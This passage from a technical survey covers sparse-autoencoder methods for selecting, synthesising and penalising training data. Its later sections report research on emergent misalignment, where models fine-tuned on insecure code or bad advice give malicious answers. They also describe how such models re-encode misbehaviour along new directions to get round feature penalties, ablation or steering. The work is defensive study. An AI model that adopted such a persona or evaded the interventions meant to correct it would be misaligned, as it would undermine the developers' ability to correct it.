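The SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, trained to reconstruct the vector from its first 1,024 features alone, from its first 4,096, and from all 16,384. This tends to make the early features broad and the later ones specific. Each specific feature gets up to four broader parents, chosen by the share of the conversations activating the specific feature that also activate the parent. If 90 of 100 conversations that activate a sourdough feature also activate a baking feature, baking scores 0.9 as a parent. A conversation about sourdough then counts partly towards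 baking too.

GreedSelect treats a feature as finished once a single example has activated it. H-MSAE continues to reward further examples, but by less each time. Leaving out a small constant and the weights for the three levels, it tries to maximise

coverage = Σ_f (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢf)^0.85

where zᵢf is the activation of feature f on selected conversation i, including what f receives from more specific features, and wᵢ increases with a quality score. The first unit of activation on a feature adds 1 to the total, the second 0.80, the tenth 0.61 and the hundredth 0.43. At each step, the algorithm samples up to 43 conversations and takes the one that adds most. Because the quality scorer favours short examples, Cui and colleagues also divide the pool into 40 groups by length and give the longer groups larger quotas.

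The scores below are averages, with half the weight on standard benchmarks and half on a judge model's ratings. MIG is an earlier method that has a language model tag every example, then selects examples for quality and variety of tags.

| Model | Random 50,000 | MIG | H-MSAE | All 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.33 | 45.32 | 46.31 | 44.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.54 | 57.39 | 58.18 | 57.15 |
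| Qwen3-8B | 57.33 | 60.63 | 61.61 | 56.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.31 | 50.79 | 51.83 | 53.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.13 | 51.21 | 51.28 | 49.91 |

H-MSAE has the best average of any 50,000-example subset in every row. But on Llama and Mistral, its gain over random selection comes entirely from the judge model's ratings. The random subset scored higher on the standard benchmarks, by 1.5 points on Llama and 0.5 on Mistral.

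The controls on Qwen3-4B help separate the effect of the SAE from those of length and quality. Each figure is an average over three training runs, except the one for uniform random selection, which comes from a single run.

| How the 50,000 examples were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | 55.54 |
| GreedSelect, rerun by Cui and colleagues | 55.74 |
| SimScale, rerun by Cui and colleagues | 56.45 |
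| Random, with H-MSAE's length quotas | 56.64 |
| Highest quality scores, with the same quotas | 58.14 |
| H-MSAE | 58.86 |

Selecting data with H-MSAE instead of uniformly at random gains 3.3 points. Length quotas alone account for about 1.1 points and the quality score for another 1.5, which leaves 0.7 for feature coverage. The two scores that differ by 0.7 have standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.43, so the coverage effect is probably real, but it is the smallest of the three. The links between specific and broad features matter even less, since the same features without the links scored 58.71.

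Both methods from 2025 scored below random selection with length quotas. A competitor ran this comparison on subsets at least ten times as large as Yang and colleagues used, so it doesn't overturn their results on smaller ones. But it suggests that counting each feature once is a poor rule for choosing 50,000 examples.

Speed may be a stronger argument for the SAE. H-MSAE took 7 hours and 22 minutes to select its subset. Most of that time went to embedding and quality scoring, while training the SAE and encoding the pool took about five minutes. MIG took over 36 hours because of the tagging.

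### Selecting by strength or by resemblance to a task

Coverage records only that a feature is active. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, also use how strongly and how consistently it is active. They score each feature as

importance = (mean activation × length of its direction) / entropy of its nonzero activations

so that frequent, strong and steady features come first. They then keep the examples that most strongly activate the top five, one of which they replace at random for variety. With only 100 training examples for Qwen3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with a reference model's, from 12.00% for random selection to 13.66%. Two methods without an SAE reached 14.77% and 15.60%. On Llama 3.1 8B the SAE method came first with 0.95%, but the test had 300 prompts, so that is about three wins.

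The top four features were the same for both datasets. They may well reflect something common to most chat data, in which case selecting for them would not capture what makes a particular dataset useful.

Features can also help match examples to a known task. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (Ma, Shang and colleagues, 2025) presents MONA, a method that averages each example's feature activations over its tokens. It then averages the activations of a few target examples to form a prototype. To measure how similar an example is to the prototype, MONA compares their activations for each feature and divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. For example, activations of (2, 0, 1) and a prototype of (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of 2/4, or 0.5.

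Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.75 over five benchmarks when trained on the 5% of OpenHermes that MONA selected. Random selection gave 52.69, the full pool 54.23, and DSIR, a method based on shallow text features, 54.74. Most of the gain over random selection therefore seems to come from choosing data to match the target, and about one point from the SAE. On OLMo-7B, MONA beat random selection by six points, but BM25, a standard keyword search method, came within half a point of MONA.

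The same approach extends to reinforcement learning, where the order of the problems also matters. In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) use features to choose, order and batch maths problems. They look at which features a problem activates, and project its gradient onto the features to estimate how training on it would change them. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, their method raised GRPO's average accuracy by 3.1% and reached the target accuracy in 42% fewer steps.

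### Writing examples for missing features

Selecting data can't add examples that the pool lacks. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to find the gaps and a language model to fill them. The method starts from a small seed dataset and a large anchor dataset that represents the target task. GPT-4o mini is given the passages that most activate each feature and classifies the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For toxicity detection, it classified a feature active on questions about whom to rob as relevant and one active on the word "According" as irrelevant.

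Their measure, feature activation coverage, is the number of relevant features active in the training data divided by the number active in the anchor data. If the anchor data activate 40 relevant features and the seed data 28 of those, coverage is 70% and 12 features are missing. For each missing feature, the method then works in two steps:

1. A language model writes several candidates from the feature's description. The SAE scores them, and the method keeps one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
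2. The language model sees this pair as a demonstration and writes new examples. The SAE discards those below a threshold, and the strongest go into the training set.

The contrasting pair gives the generator a clearer target than the description alone. The two-step version covered more features than a one-step version at every threshold tested.

The resulting data outperformed data from seven other synthesis methods on all four tasks. On toxicity detection, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks toxic texts above the others, was 62.6%. It was 58.8% for the best rival method and 49.6% for the full human-annotated dataset. Accuracy in reward modelling was 76.2%, compared with 72.8% for the best rival. On AlpacaEval 2, the model trained on 2,000 synthetic examples had a win rate of 21.3%, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to the result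 of training on 300,000 examples from MAGPIE, an earlier synthetic dataset.

Coverage correlated with the toxicity score at 0.95 across datasets. That correlation alone is weak evidence that coverage raises the score, because a method could raise both for separate reasons. A more convincing test varied the share of missing features that the synthetic data covered, from 30% to 100%. The score rose at each step, even with the total fixed at 200 examples, so the gain didn't come simply from having more data. Data based on Llama's features and written by Llama also improved Mistral and Qwen models, by more than it improved Llama.

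Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that the trained model's error is bounded by a sampling error plus a term for the distance between the target data and the synthetic data. That distance depends partly on how far their feature distributions differ, which is a reason to match those distributions. The algorithm does this only loosely, because it counts a feature as covered if it appears at least once. A feature active in 20% of the target texts would count as covered even if it were active in only one of 2,000 synthetic examples. Li and colleagues also warn that features from a single layer may be too little for complex reasoning, citing preliminary results on maths and coding.

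### Qwen-Scope's safety data

*Qwen-Scope* synthesizes training data for refusals. The Qwen team took its seed examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, some worded plainly and others worded like attempts to get around a model's safety training. The team used an SAE on layer 30 of Qwen3-8B to find which features these examples activated. A judge model rated every feature's description for relevance to safety, and the team synthesized new examples mainly for the relevant features that no seed example activated.

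GPT-4 wrote a plain prompt for each target feature and then wrote disguised versions of it. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the responses, refusing the harmful prompts and answering the harmless ones. The team kept a prompt only if it activated its target feature. The finished set covered 99.74% of the target features, far more than the same number of safety examples written without targets did.

The filter almost guarantees coverage this high. It keeps only prompts that activate their target feature, so a feature stays uncovered only if the generator never managed to activate it. Coverage also doesn't depend on the responses. If they were swapped, so that every harmful request met with compliance and every harmless one with refusal, coverage would still be 99.74%, but a model trained on the data would learn the opposite behaviour.

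The list of missing features also depends on the SAE, and a second SAE trained from a different random start could give a different list. A generator may activate a feature with a few characteristic words without expressing the behaviour that the label describes. If the model being trained also writes the examples, such errors can feed back into it, as covered in the later discussion of how training spoils features. The Qwen team calls coverage a proxy that does not guarantee better behaviour, and tested the trained models directly.

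For this test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples from Alpaca plus various safety mixtures. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts the model complied with, and false refusals are the share of harmless prompts it refused.

| Safety data added | Attack success | False refusals | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75 |
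| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75 |

A model trained on 8,000 feature-driven safety examples came within a point of the accuracy reached with 120,000 real ones. Training on feature-driven examples also gave higher scores than training on random synthetic examples on IFEval (53.23 against 48.98) and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (77.03 against 74.45). The results were very close when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the examples instead.

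In every row, safety accuracy equals 100 minus the average of the two error rates, so it can rise even when one of them gets worse. Compared with random synthesis, the feature-driven data made the model much less likely to refuse harmless requests, with false refusals falling from 36.0% to 20.5%, but no better at refusing harmful ones, with attack success rising from 20.0% to 24.0%. The 5.75-point improvement in safety accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer false refusals.

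The rise in attack success could be noise. All the rates are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test with 200 prompts of each kind. If so, the 4-point rise amounts to eight prompts, or about one standard error, and the drop in false refusals amounts to 31 prompts, or about 3.5 standard errors. The table gives only one result per mixture, so it doesn't show how much the rates would vary between training runs.

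If the results are taken at face value, the better choice depends on how bad each error is. Safety accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad. The feature-driven mixture is better as long as complying with a harmful prompt is less than about 3.9 times as bad as refusing a harmless one (15.5 divided by 4). Above that ratio, the random synthetic data are better, even though their safety accuracy is almost six points lower.

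## Penalising unwanted features during fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on good answers but does little to discourage a rare fault. Penalising a related feature discourages the fault directly, by increasing the training loss whenever the feature is too active. The most thoroughly tested example is SASFT, which researchers at Alibaba developed to stop unexpected code-switching, such as when a model inserts a few Chinese characters into a Thai answer.

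Such slips are rare but occur in many models. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested leading commercial models of the time on translation. GPT-5-Chat put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its responses and Qwen3-235B in 2.27%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had none.

SFT has trouble with faults this rare because the cross-entropy gradient pushes down the score of each wrong token with a strength equal to the probability the model gives that token. If all Chinese tokens together have a probability of 0.001 at some point in a Thai answer, the total push against them is 0.001.

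### Evidence that the feature causes the switch

As described earlier, the Chinese feature becomes more active before a model accidentally switches to Chinese, and subtracting the feature makes the switch less likely. Deng and colleagues found this pattern in all five models they tested, using almost 35,000 prompts in six languages.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the Chinese feature's direction at a randomly chosen token in 100 responses that contained no Chinese. All the models began to switch to Chinese, more often as the added amount grew. Adding an English feature made little difference. Because the token was random, this shows that the feature can cause a switch in the middle of ordinary text, which the subtraction experiment could not show.

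Deng and colleagues advise against subtracting the feature every time the model runs, because the subtraction has to be large to work well. They suspect that the model also carries language features in earlier layers, which an edit at the final layer doesn't change. Large edits, or edits at many layers, can harm other abilities. If fine-tuning trains the model to keep the feature low, developers don't have to intervene at run time.

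### Building the loss

While the model writes Thai, its Chinese feature should be no more active than it normally is on Thai text. Call the feature's pre-activation f and its usual level on Thai text α. The excess is then f − α. A negative excess is harmless, so ReLU replaces it with zero. Adding up the excesses for all the selected features and giving the sum a weight λ produces the SASFT loss:

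loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₛ ReLU(fₛ − αₛ)

The sum runs over the features s that rank highest for the unwanted language on the monolinguality score. Deng and colleagues estimate each feature's usual level in advance, separately for each language the model might be writing in. They average the penalty over training text in every language except the unwanted one, because a model answering in Chinese, for example, should not be penalised for using Chinese.

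For example, suppose the Chinese feature's usual level on Thai text is −0.4 and its pre-activation at one token of a Thai answer is 1.1. The penalty is 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5. With λ = 0.0005, the value Deng and colleagues chose for Qwen3-8B, this adds 0.00075 to the loss. At a token where the pre-activation is −0.6, the penalty is zero because the feature is below its usual level.

As long as there is any excess, the penalty pushes on the activation with the same strength, however unlikely a Chinese token is. This distinguishes SASFT from a simpler method that Deng and colleagues also tested, which adds β times the total probability of all Chinese tokens to the loss. For a rare token, the gradient of that penalty is about β times the token's probability. Adding it multiplies the push from cross-entropy by roughly 1 + β, so a push of 0.001 remains small unless β is very large. This difference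 could explain why the feature penalty usually works better, but the experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

### The threshold and the layers

Using each feature's usual level in each language as the threshold worked better in the tests than the simpler choice of zero. With a zero threshold, the Chinese feature in the example above could rise from −0.4 to 0 without any penalty, and a feature whose usual level was positive would be penalised for normal activity. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 0.49% of responses with a zero threshold, compared with 0.22% with the usual level. On Gemma-2-2B, a zero threshold raised switching to Russian from 0.57% to 0.90%, while the usual level lowered it to 0.22%.

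The usual level is an average, so many normal tokens exceed it, and the penalty acts mostly on ordinary text. The example answers are supposed to stay in one language, so they contain few moments just before a switch for the penalty to act on. SASFT therefore relies on the model learning to keep the Chinese feature lower in general, and on this carrying over to the rare moments when it would otherwise have switched.

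The main experiments penalise the top two features in each of the last two layers. When Deng and colleagues penalised one layer at a time, the results generally got worse the further that layer was from the output, probably because later layers also add to the residual stream and can put the Chinese direction back. Penalising several layers together gave lower and steadier rates. Using several features also helped with Chinese, but made less difference with Russian.

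The choice of SAE seems to matter little for finding these features. Across six Gemma SAEs with different widths and levels of sparsity, the top Chinese features typically had cosine similarities above 0.85 with one another, as did the top Korean features.

Deng and colleagues also tried penalising the model when the feature for the *correct* language fell below its usual level. This usually helped, but less than suppressing the wrong language. On Gemma-2-2B, however, strengthening the Arabic feature raised the rate of switching from Arabic to Chinese from 1.14% to 1.31%, while penalising the Chinese features cut it to 0.61%.

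### How the experiments worked

The experiments cover five base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and three unwanted languages (Chinese, Russian and Korean). For each language, Deng and colleagues built two training sets, one with about 210,000 examples and one with about 110,000. Nearly half of each set is in English and nearly half is in the unwanted language. Most other languages, including Thai and Arabic, have only about 1,000 examples each. A model in the Chinese experiment is trained on far more Chinese than Thai, which probably makes it more likely to switch into Chinese.

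To measure switching, they prompted each model in three other languages and sampled eight responses per prompt, for 27,568 responses in the Chinese and Russian tests and 32,448 in the Korean test. A response counted as a switch if it contained even one character in the unwanted script. Software can easily tell Chinese, Russian and Korean scripts apart, but the same check couldn't find a French word in an English answer because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

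They compared SASFT with plain SFT and two other methods. One is the token penalty described above. The other applies GRPO after plain SFT, using the percentage of words in the right language as the reward, an approach DeepSeek had used for its R1 model.

### Results

With the larger training sets, SASFT changed the share of responses that switched as follows.

| Model | To Chinese, SFT → SASFT | To Russian, SFT → SASFT | To Korean, SFT → SASFT |
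|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74% → 0.42% | 0.57% → 0.22% | 3.45% → 0.73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78% → 0.41% | 0.12% → 0.01% | 0.81% → 0.13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16% → 0.28% | 0.67% → 0.28% | 0.57% → 0.46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% → 0.22% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.36% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96% → 0.66% | 0.16% → 0.07% | 0.43% → 0.07% |

SASFT reduced switching in all 30 combinations of model, language and training set size, and by more than half in 23. It also had the lowest rate of the four methods in 28. The language reward did better in the other two, with 0.37% against SASFT's 0.46% for Llama's switches to Korean, and 0.06% against 0.07% for Qwen3-8B's switches to Russian. The second gap is about three responses.

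The other methods were less reliable. With the smaller Korean set, the reward raised Llama's switching from 0.37% to 0.95%, and with the larger set, the token penalty made Gemma-2-9B switch to Chinese more often. There may have been too few switches for the reward to penalise. If 0.81% of responses contain a switch, only about 6% of groups of eight rollouts contain one. The GRPO runs were also short, at 10,000 samples, so they don't show that a longer run would fail.

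The two Qwen models differ sharply on Chinese. These are the rates with the larger training set.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Reduction | Qwen3-8B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 0.81% | | 0.96% | |
| Language reward | 0.66% | 19% | 0.70% | 27% |
| Token penalty | 0.53% | 35% | 0.70% | 27% |
| SASFT | 0.22% | 73% | 0.66% | 31% |

On the smaller model, SASFT is clearly the best method. On the larger one, it leaves about 182 switched responses and the token penalty leaves about 193, but chance alone would move each count by about 14. A developer who wants to stop Qwen3-8B from switching into Chinese could get much the same result with the token penalty, which doesn't need an SAE.

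*Qwen-Scope*, which reprints the Qwen results, understates the effect of the language reward. It reports a 14% reduction on Qwen3-8B, but a drop from 0.96% to 0.70% is a 27% reduction. Three other percentages it reports for the reward on this model don't match their rates, and two of those also understate the reduction.

Model size alone doesn't explain the weak result, since SASFT cut switching to Chinese by 76% on Llama-3.1-8B and switching to Korean by 84% on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B may represent Chinese with more features than the few that SASFT penalises, which would fit the finding that extra features help more with Chinese than with Russian. The weight λ was also half as large for Qwen3-8B as for Qwen3-1.7B, although Deng and colleagues chose both values by search.

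### Side effects

Deng and colleagues tested the models on multilingual versions of standard benchmarks and describe the losses as usually within one or two points. Most of the results fit that description, but some losses are much larger. Gemma-2-9B's translation score on Flores fell from 30.51 to 22.93 with the larger Russian set. Qwen3-8B lost 5.24 points on HumanEval, a coding test, with the smaller Russian set, and about four points on Flores with both Korean sets.

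Some scores also rose substantially. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 8.28 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The rival methods also produced large changes. With the language reward, Qwen3-8B lost 11.99 points on HellaSwag in one setting. Some of these changes are therefore probably due to variation between training runs.

The translation losses are harder to explain as noise. SASFT lowered the Flores score in 19 of the 30 settings, mostly by about a point or less. In the setting where Gemma-2-9B lost 7.58 points, the reward and the token penalty each changed its score by less than 0.2. One would also expect SASFT to damage translation, because a model translating from Russian has to represent Russian while it writes another language. The experiments don't test that explanation, but anyone using SASFT on a translation model should measure translation separately.

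Stray characters can also be blocked while the model generates text, without fine-tuning or an SAE. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, or gate, to read the model's final hidden state and predict which families of scripts the next token may use. The gate then blocks tokens from the others. This usually leaves a good alternative. When Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching languages, a token in the right language was among its top three choices 99% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gate reduced stray Chinese and Japanese characters from 1.0% to 0.0% in a translation test. These figures come from a different test and can't be compared directly with SASFT's. The gate has to run at every step of generation, while SASFT adds no computation after training.

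### Why language switching is a favourable case

A correct Thai answer almost never needs a Chinese character, so the model can learn to write Thai through cross-entropy while the penalty reduces the Chinese feature's activation. Because reducing this activation doesn't make the example answers less likely, the two terms of the loss should rarely conflict.

This would no longer hold if English were the unwanted language. Zhang and colleagues point out that Thai or Chinese text often needs terms such as "Python" or "iPhone", and that a language lesson has to mix languages. Penalising the English feature would discourage correct text in these cases.

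Reasoning is another doubtful case. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) analyses more than 80,000 reasoning traces and finds that dense language switching is associated with wrong answers, while switching that preserves meaning is associated with correct ones. These are only correlations, but Zhang and colleagues recount that a language reward measurably reduced DeepSeek-R1's performance. Deng and colleagues ran the Qwen models with thinking mode off, so their results don't show how SASFT would affect long reasoning.

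Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use a penalty in *CRISP* to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They penalise features that are active on expert virology texts, but the model also needs some of the same concepts to answer harmless biology questions. They therefore add a second term to keep the model's activations on general biology close to those of the original model, and a third to protect its fluency. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. Fluency still dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

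The conflict is sharper still when the training data themselves teach bad behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give wrong financial advice. Training of this kind can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice without the wider misbehaviour, so they penalised 20 features that they had linked to the latter by steering. Their penalty is

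λ Σₛ ReLU(fₛ − fₛ,base)²

Here f is the SAE activation in the model being trained, and f_base is the activation of the same feature, at the same token, in a frozen copy of the original model. For features that misbehaviour lowers, the two are swapped. This replaces SASFT's average with a separate threshold for every token, as Deng and colleagues suggest for their own method, but it requires an extra pass through the frozen model. Squaring also makes the gradient grow with the excess, so the penalty does little to correct small deviations.

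Without the penalty, the fine-tuned model misbehaved on 40% of unrelated test prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no other effect. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the responses were then incoherent. Penalising random features instead worked much less well or not at all.

The penalty was applied at layer 20 of 32. Applying it at the final layer had a much weaker effect, the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found for language. Freezing the layers after layer 20 stopped them from adapting to bypass the penalty, and misbehaviour fell to 3% with hardly any rise in incoherence. All these results come from a single pass through the data. With more passes, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

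## Removing, inserting or predicting features inside the model as it trains

A penalty such as SASFT's leaves an unwanted feature in place but raises the training loss when the model uses it. Other methods change what the model computes during training, either by deleting features from its activations or by inserting an SAE between its layers. Meta had a model predict SAE features throughout pretraining.

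### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced the deletion method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, usually shortened to CAFT. It is meant for training data that teach two things at once when the developer wants only one of them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept.
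2. Fine-tune on the original data, deleting those directions on every forward pass.
3. Stop deleting them when training ends, and run the model normally.

Deleting a single direction d of length 1 changes the activation h to h − (h · d)d. Deleting several directions one at a time can bring back part of an earlier one, because SAE directions are rarely perpendicular. For example, if h = (2, 1, 3) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), deleting the first gives (0, 1, 3). Deleting the second then gives (−0.48, 0.36, 3), which again has a component along the first. Deleting the plane that contains both directions avoids this and leaves (0, 0, 3).

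Later layers can't read the concept at that point, so they can't learn to depend on it there. The gradient along the deleted directions is zero, so training doesn't push earlier layers to write more of the concept there either. Ideally, the model learns the task by other means, and the concept has gained no new role when it comes back in step 3.

CAFT can take its directions from an SAE or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. To study emergent misalignment, Casademunt and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, apply PCA to the resulting changes in its activations, and read the texts that lie furthest along each component. With an SAE, they read the texts that most activate each candidate feature. Either way, someone has to decide which directions look unwanted.

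Their main test trains Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write insecure code, which also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They report that CAFT made such answers about a tenth as common. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists the two versions side by side. The last column shows how well the model learned its narrow task, on which it scored 39.9% before this training.

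| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers, ignoring incoherent ones | Insecure code on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The CAFT rows appear to come from the original paper and the first row from a new run, so the two CAFT rows are easier to compare with each other than with ordinary fine-tuning. SAE features preserved slightly more of the task performance, but principal components prevented much more misalignment. One likely reason is that the components come from the changes this fine-tuning causes. An SAE's dictionary is fixed beforehand and may spread the same change over many features, some of which the person selecting features will miss.

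Casademunt and colleagues also tested CAFT on multiple-choice tasks with a spurious correlation. Two cues always point to the same answer in the training questions, so the model cannot learn from the data which cue the developer intends it to use. In the test questions, the cues point to different answers. Ablating the concept behind the unwanted cue during training led models to rely more on the intended one. The choice of which directions to ablate supplies information that the training examples lack, so a wrong choice would teach the model the wrong rule.

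*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocks SAE features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes. Blocking features related to artefacts in the notes improved the model's predictions. In a control, blocking the same number of features related to mortality made the predictions worse, so the improvement can't come simply from blocking features.

Later tests of ablation found smaller effects. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, ablation reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3% (about 22 to 10 out of 800). When they trained it on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose by 0.137 with ordinary training and by 0.123 with ablation. They took the ablated directions from changes in the model's weights, so these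 results test the ablation step but provide little evidence about SAE features as a source of directions.

### Splitting a gradient update into features

CAFT's users need some idea of what a dataset will teach besides the task. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to read this from each training example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a way to divide a gradient among SAE features. Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream at token t. The score of feature i is then

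scoreᵢ = mean over tokens of aᵢₜ (dᵢ · gₜ)

The inner product dᵢ · gₜ is the rate at which the loss changes as the model's activation moves along the feature's direction. Multiplying it by the feature's activation aᵢₜ gives the most weight to tokens where the feature is strong.

In Goodfire's example, a model trains on many texts in which it does basic maths while talking like a pirate. It gets better at maths and also starts talking like a pirate all the time. The calculation below uses invented numbers for a text of two tokens.

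| Feature | Activations | Inner products with the gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 2, 3 | −0.4, −0.2 | −0.70 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 0 | −0.5, −0.9 | −0.25 |

A negative score means that a stronger feature would lower the loss. Both features would therefore tend to grow, the pirate speech feature more than the arithmetic one. In Goodfire's real decomposition, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", neither of which has much to do with maths.

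The method can miss a feature that training would newly switch on. In the table of invented numbers, the inner product with the largest magnitude, −0.9, adds nothing to the score because the arithmetic feature is inactive on that token. The scores also describe activations, but an update changes weights, and one such change can alter many features on texts unrelated to pirates. Goodfire itself calls the method "somewhat hacky".

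Goodfire wants to use the scores to let people choose what a model learns. A user might complain about the pirate talk, and software would match the complaint to feature labels and discard that part of each update. A language model given a written set of principles could make the same choice for every example. Both approaches require an algorithm that can permanently discard part of an update.

### Can the model get round a projection?

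Goodfire says that subtracting the gradient's component along the pirate direction fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept.

A model with two weights shows how that could happen. Its output is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and on pirate text a₁, a₂ and the target output are all 1. If both weights start at zero, ordinary training moves each to 0.5. If every update to w₁ is blocked, training moves w₂ to 1 instead, and the model fits the pirate text just as well.

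*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies ablation in a two-layer linear model. Ablating a₁ in the forward pass of this model has the same result, since w₂ again goes to 1. The projection deletes the chosen directions completely, so the model can get around it only by restoring the concept elsewhere. If the part of the model that reads the activations is linear, training follows the same course under ablation, an extremely strong penalty on the activation, or an extremely strong penalty on sensitivity to the activation.

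In a real network, projecting the gradient does not change the forward pass, so later layers still receive the pirate direction and can learn to rely on it more unless their own gradients are projected too. Ablation projects the direction out of the activations those layers receive, so whatever they learn during training must work without it.

Whether the model can fit the data without learning the concept probably matters more. Goodfire's claim applies only when the data imply that the model *needs* to learn the concept. A model can't predict pirate words well without learning some pirate speech, but it can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general. Removing the malicious direction therefore still leaves it a way to fit the insecure code data. That would explain why CAFT works on insecure code, and it suggests that CAFT would do badly on the pirate text.

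Ablation might even increase the pressure to learn pirate speech. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the next word is "arr" and p is 0.05, so the push is 0.95. If ablating the pirate direction lowers p to 0.01, the push rises to 0.99. If *adding* the direction raises p to 0.5, the push falls to 0.5. Preventative steering therefore adds the unwanted concept during training, which weakens the push to learn it, and removes it afterwards. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Goodfire, describes this as explaining the concept away.

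The best published test of gradient projection comes from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, again on insecure code. They compared two sources of directions:

| Source of the projected directions | Passes through the data | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled good and bad answers | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled good and bad answers | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| Weight changes from an ordinary run | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
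| Weight changes from an ordinary run | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With labelled directions, misalignment had almost returned to the ordinary 4.0% after two passes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the misaligned persona along new directions. But the model also learned much more of the task in the second pass, so some of the misalignment may have come from further training.

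Their own method, GRASP, held up for all three passes. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single pattern in the change to each weight matrix. A pattern consists of a direction v that the matrix reads and a direction u that it writes. GRASP then starts again from the original model and subtracts the matching component from every gradient g:

g becomes g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

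GRASP projects gradients at 448 matrices, using the patterns that fine-tuning had relied on. Unlike ablation, this lets the model keep using what it had already learned about the concept. The result shows that projecting gradients can work, at least within three passes through 6,000 examples. It doesn't contradict Goodfire's conditional claim, because a model can write insecure code without the persona.

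Other experiments support the idea that models learn ways round an intervention. As the previous section described, misbehaviour slowly returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer under their feature penalty at layer 20, and it still returned when they froze all the later layers. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's during text generation, so its source lay at or before that layer. They then searched again and found other features in layer 20 that could steer misbehaviour. Penalising these along with the original 20 features kept the rate of misbehaviour lower.

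Bhalla and colleagues saw something similar with steering. They wanted preference training to make a model refuse harmful requests more often, and steered it while it processed the preferred responses. After training, the refusal direction had less influence on the model, and recomputing the direction from the trained model recovered only part of its effect. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the steering. Steering *towards* refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because some of those responses were refusals, which the data trained the model to avoid.

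Goodfire's essay gives the formula and the pirate decomposition, but no experiment in which projection fails. Goodfire says that algorithms exist for selecting parts of an update but doesn't name them, although the essay lists CAFT and preventative steering among its inspirations. The methods that Bhalla and colleagues later published filter the data, change the prompts, steer activations or adjust the reward, and none selects components of a decomposed gradient. Using such a selection to teach a model the maths without the pirate speech therefore remains an aim, and most of the evidence on projection comes from other groups.

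### SAE-Tuning: fitting a model to an inserted SAE

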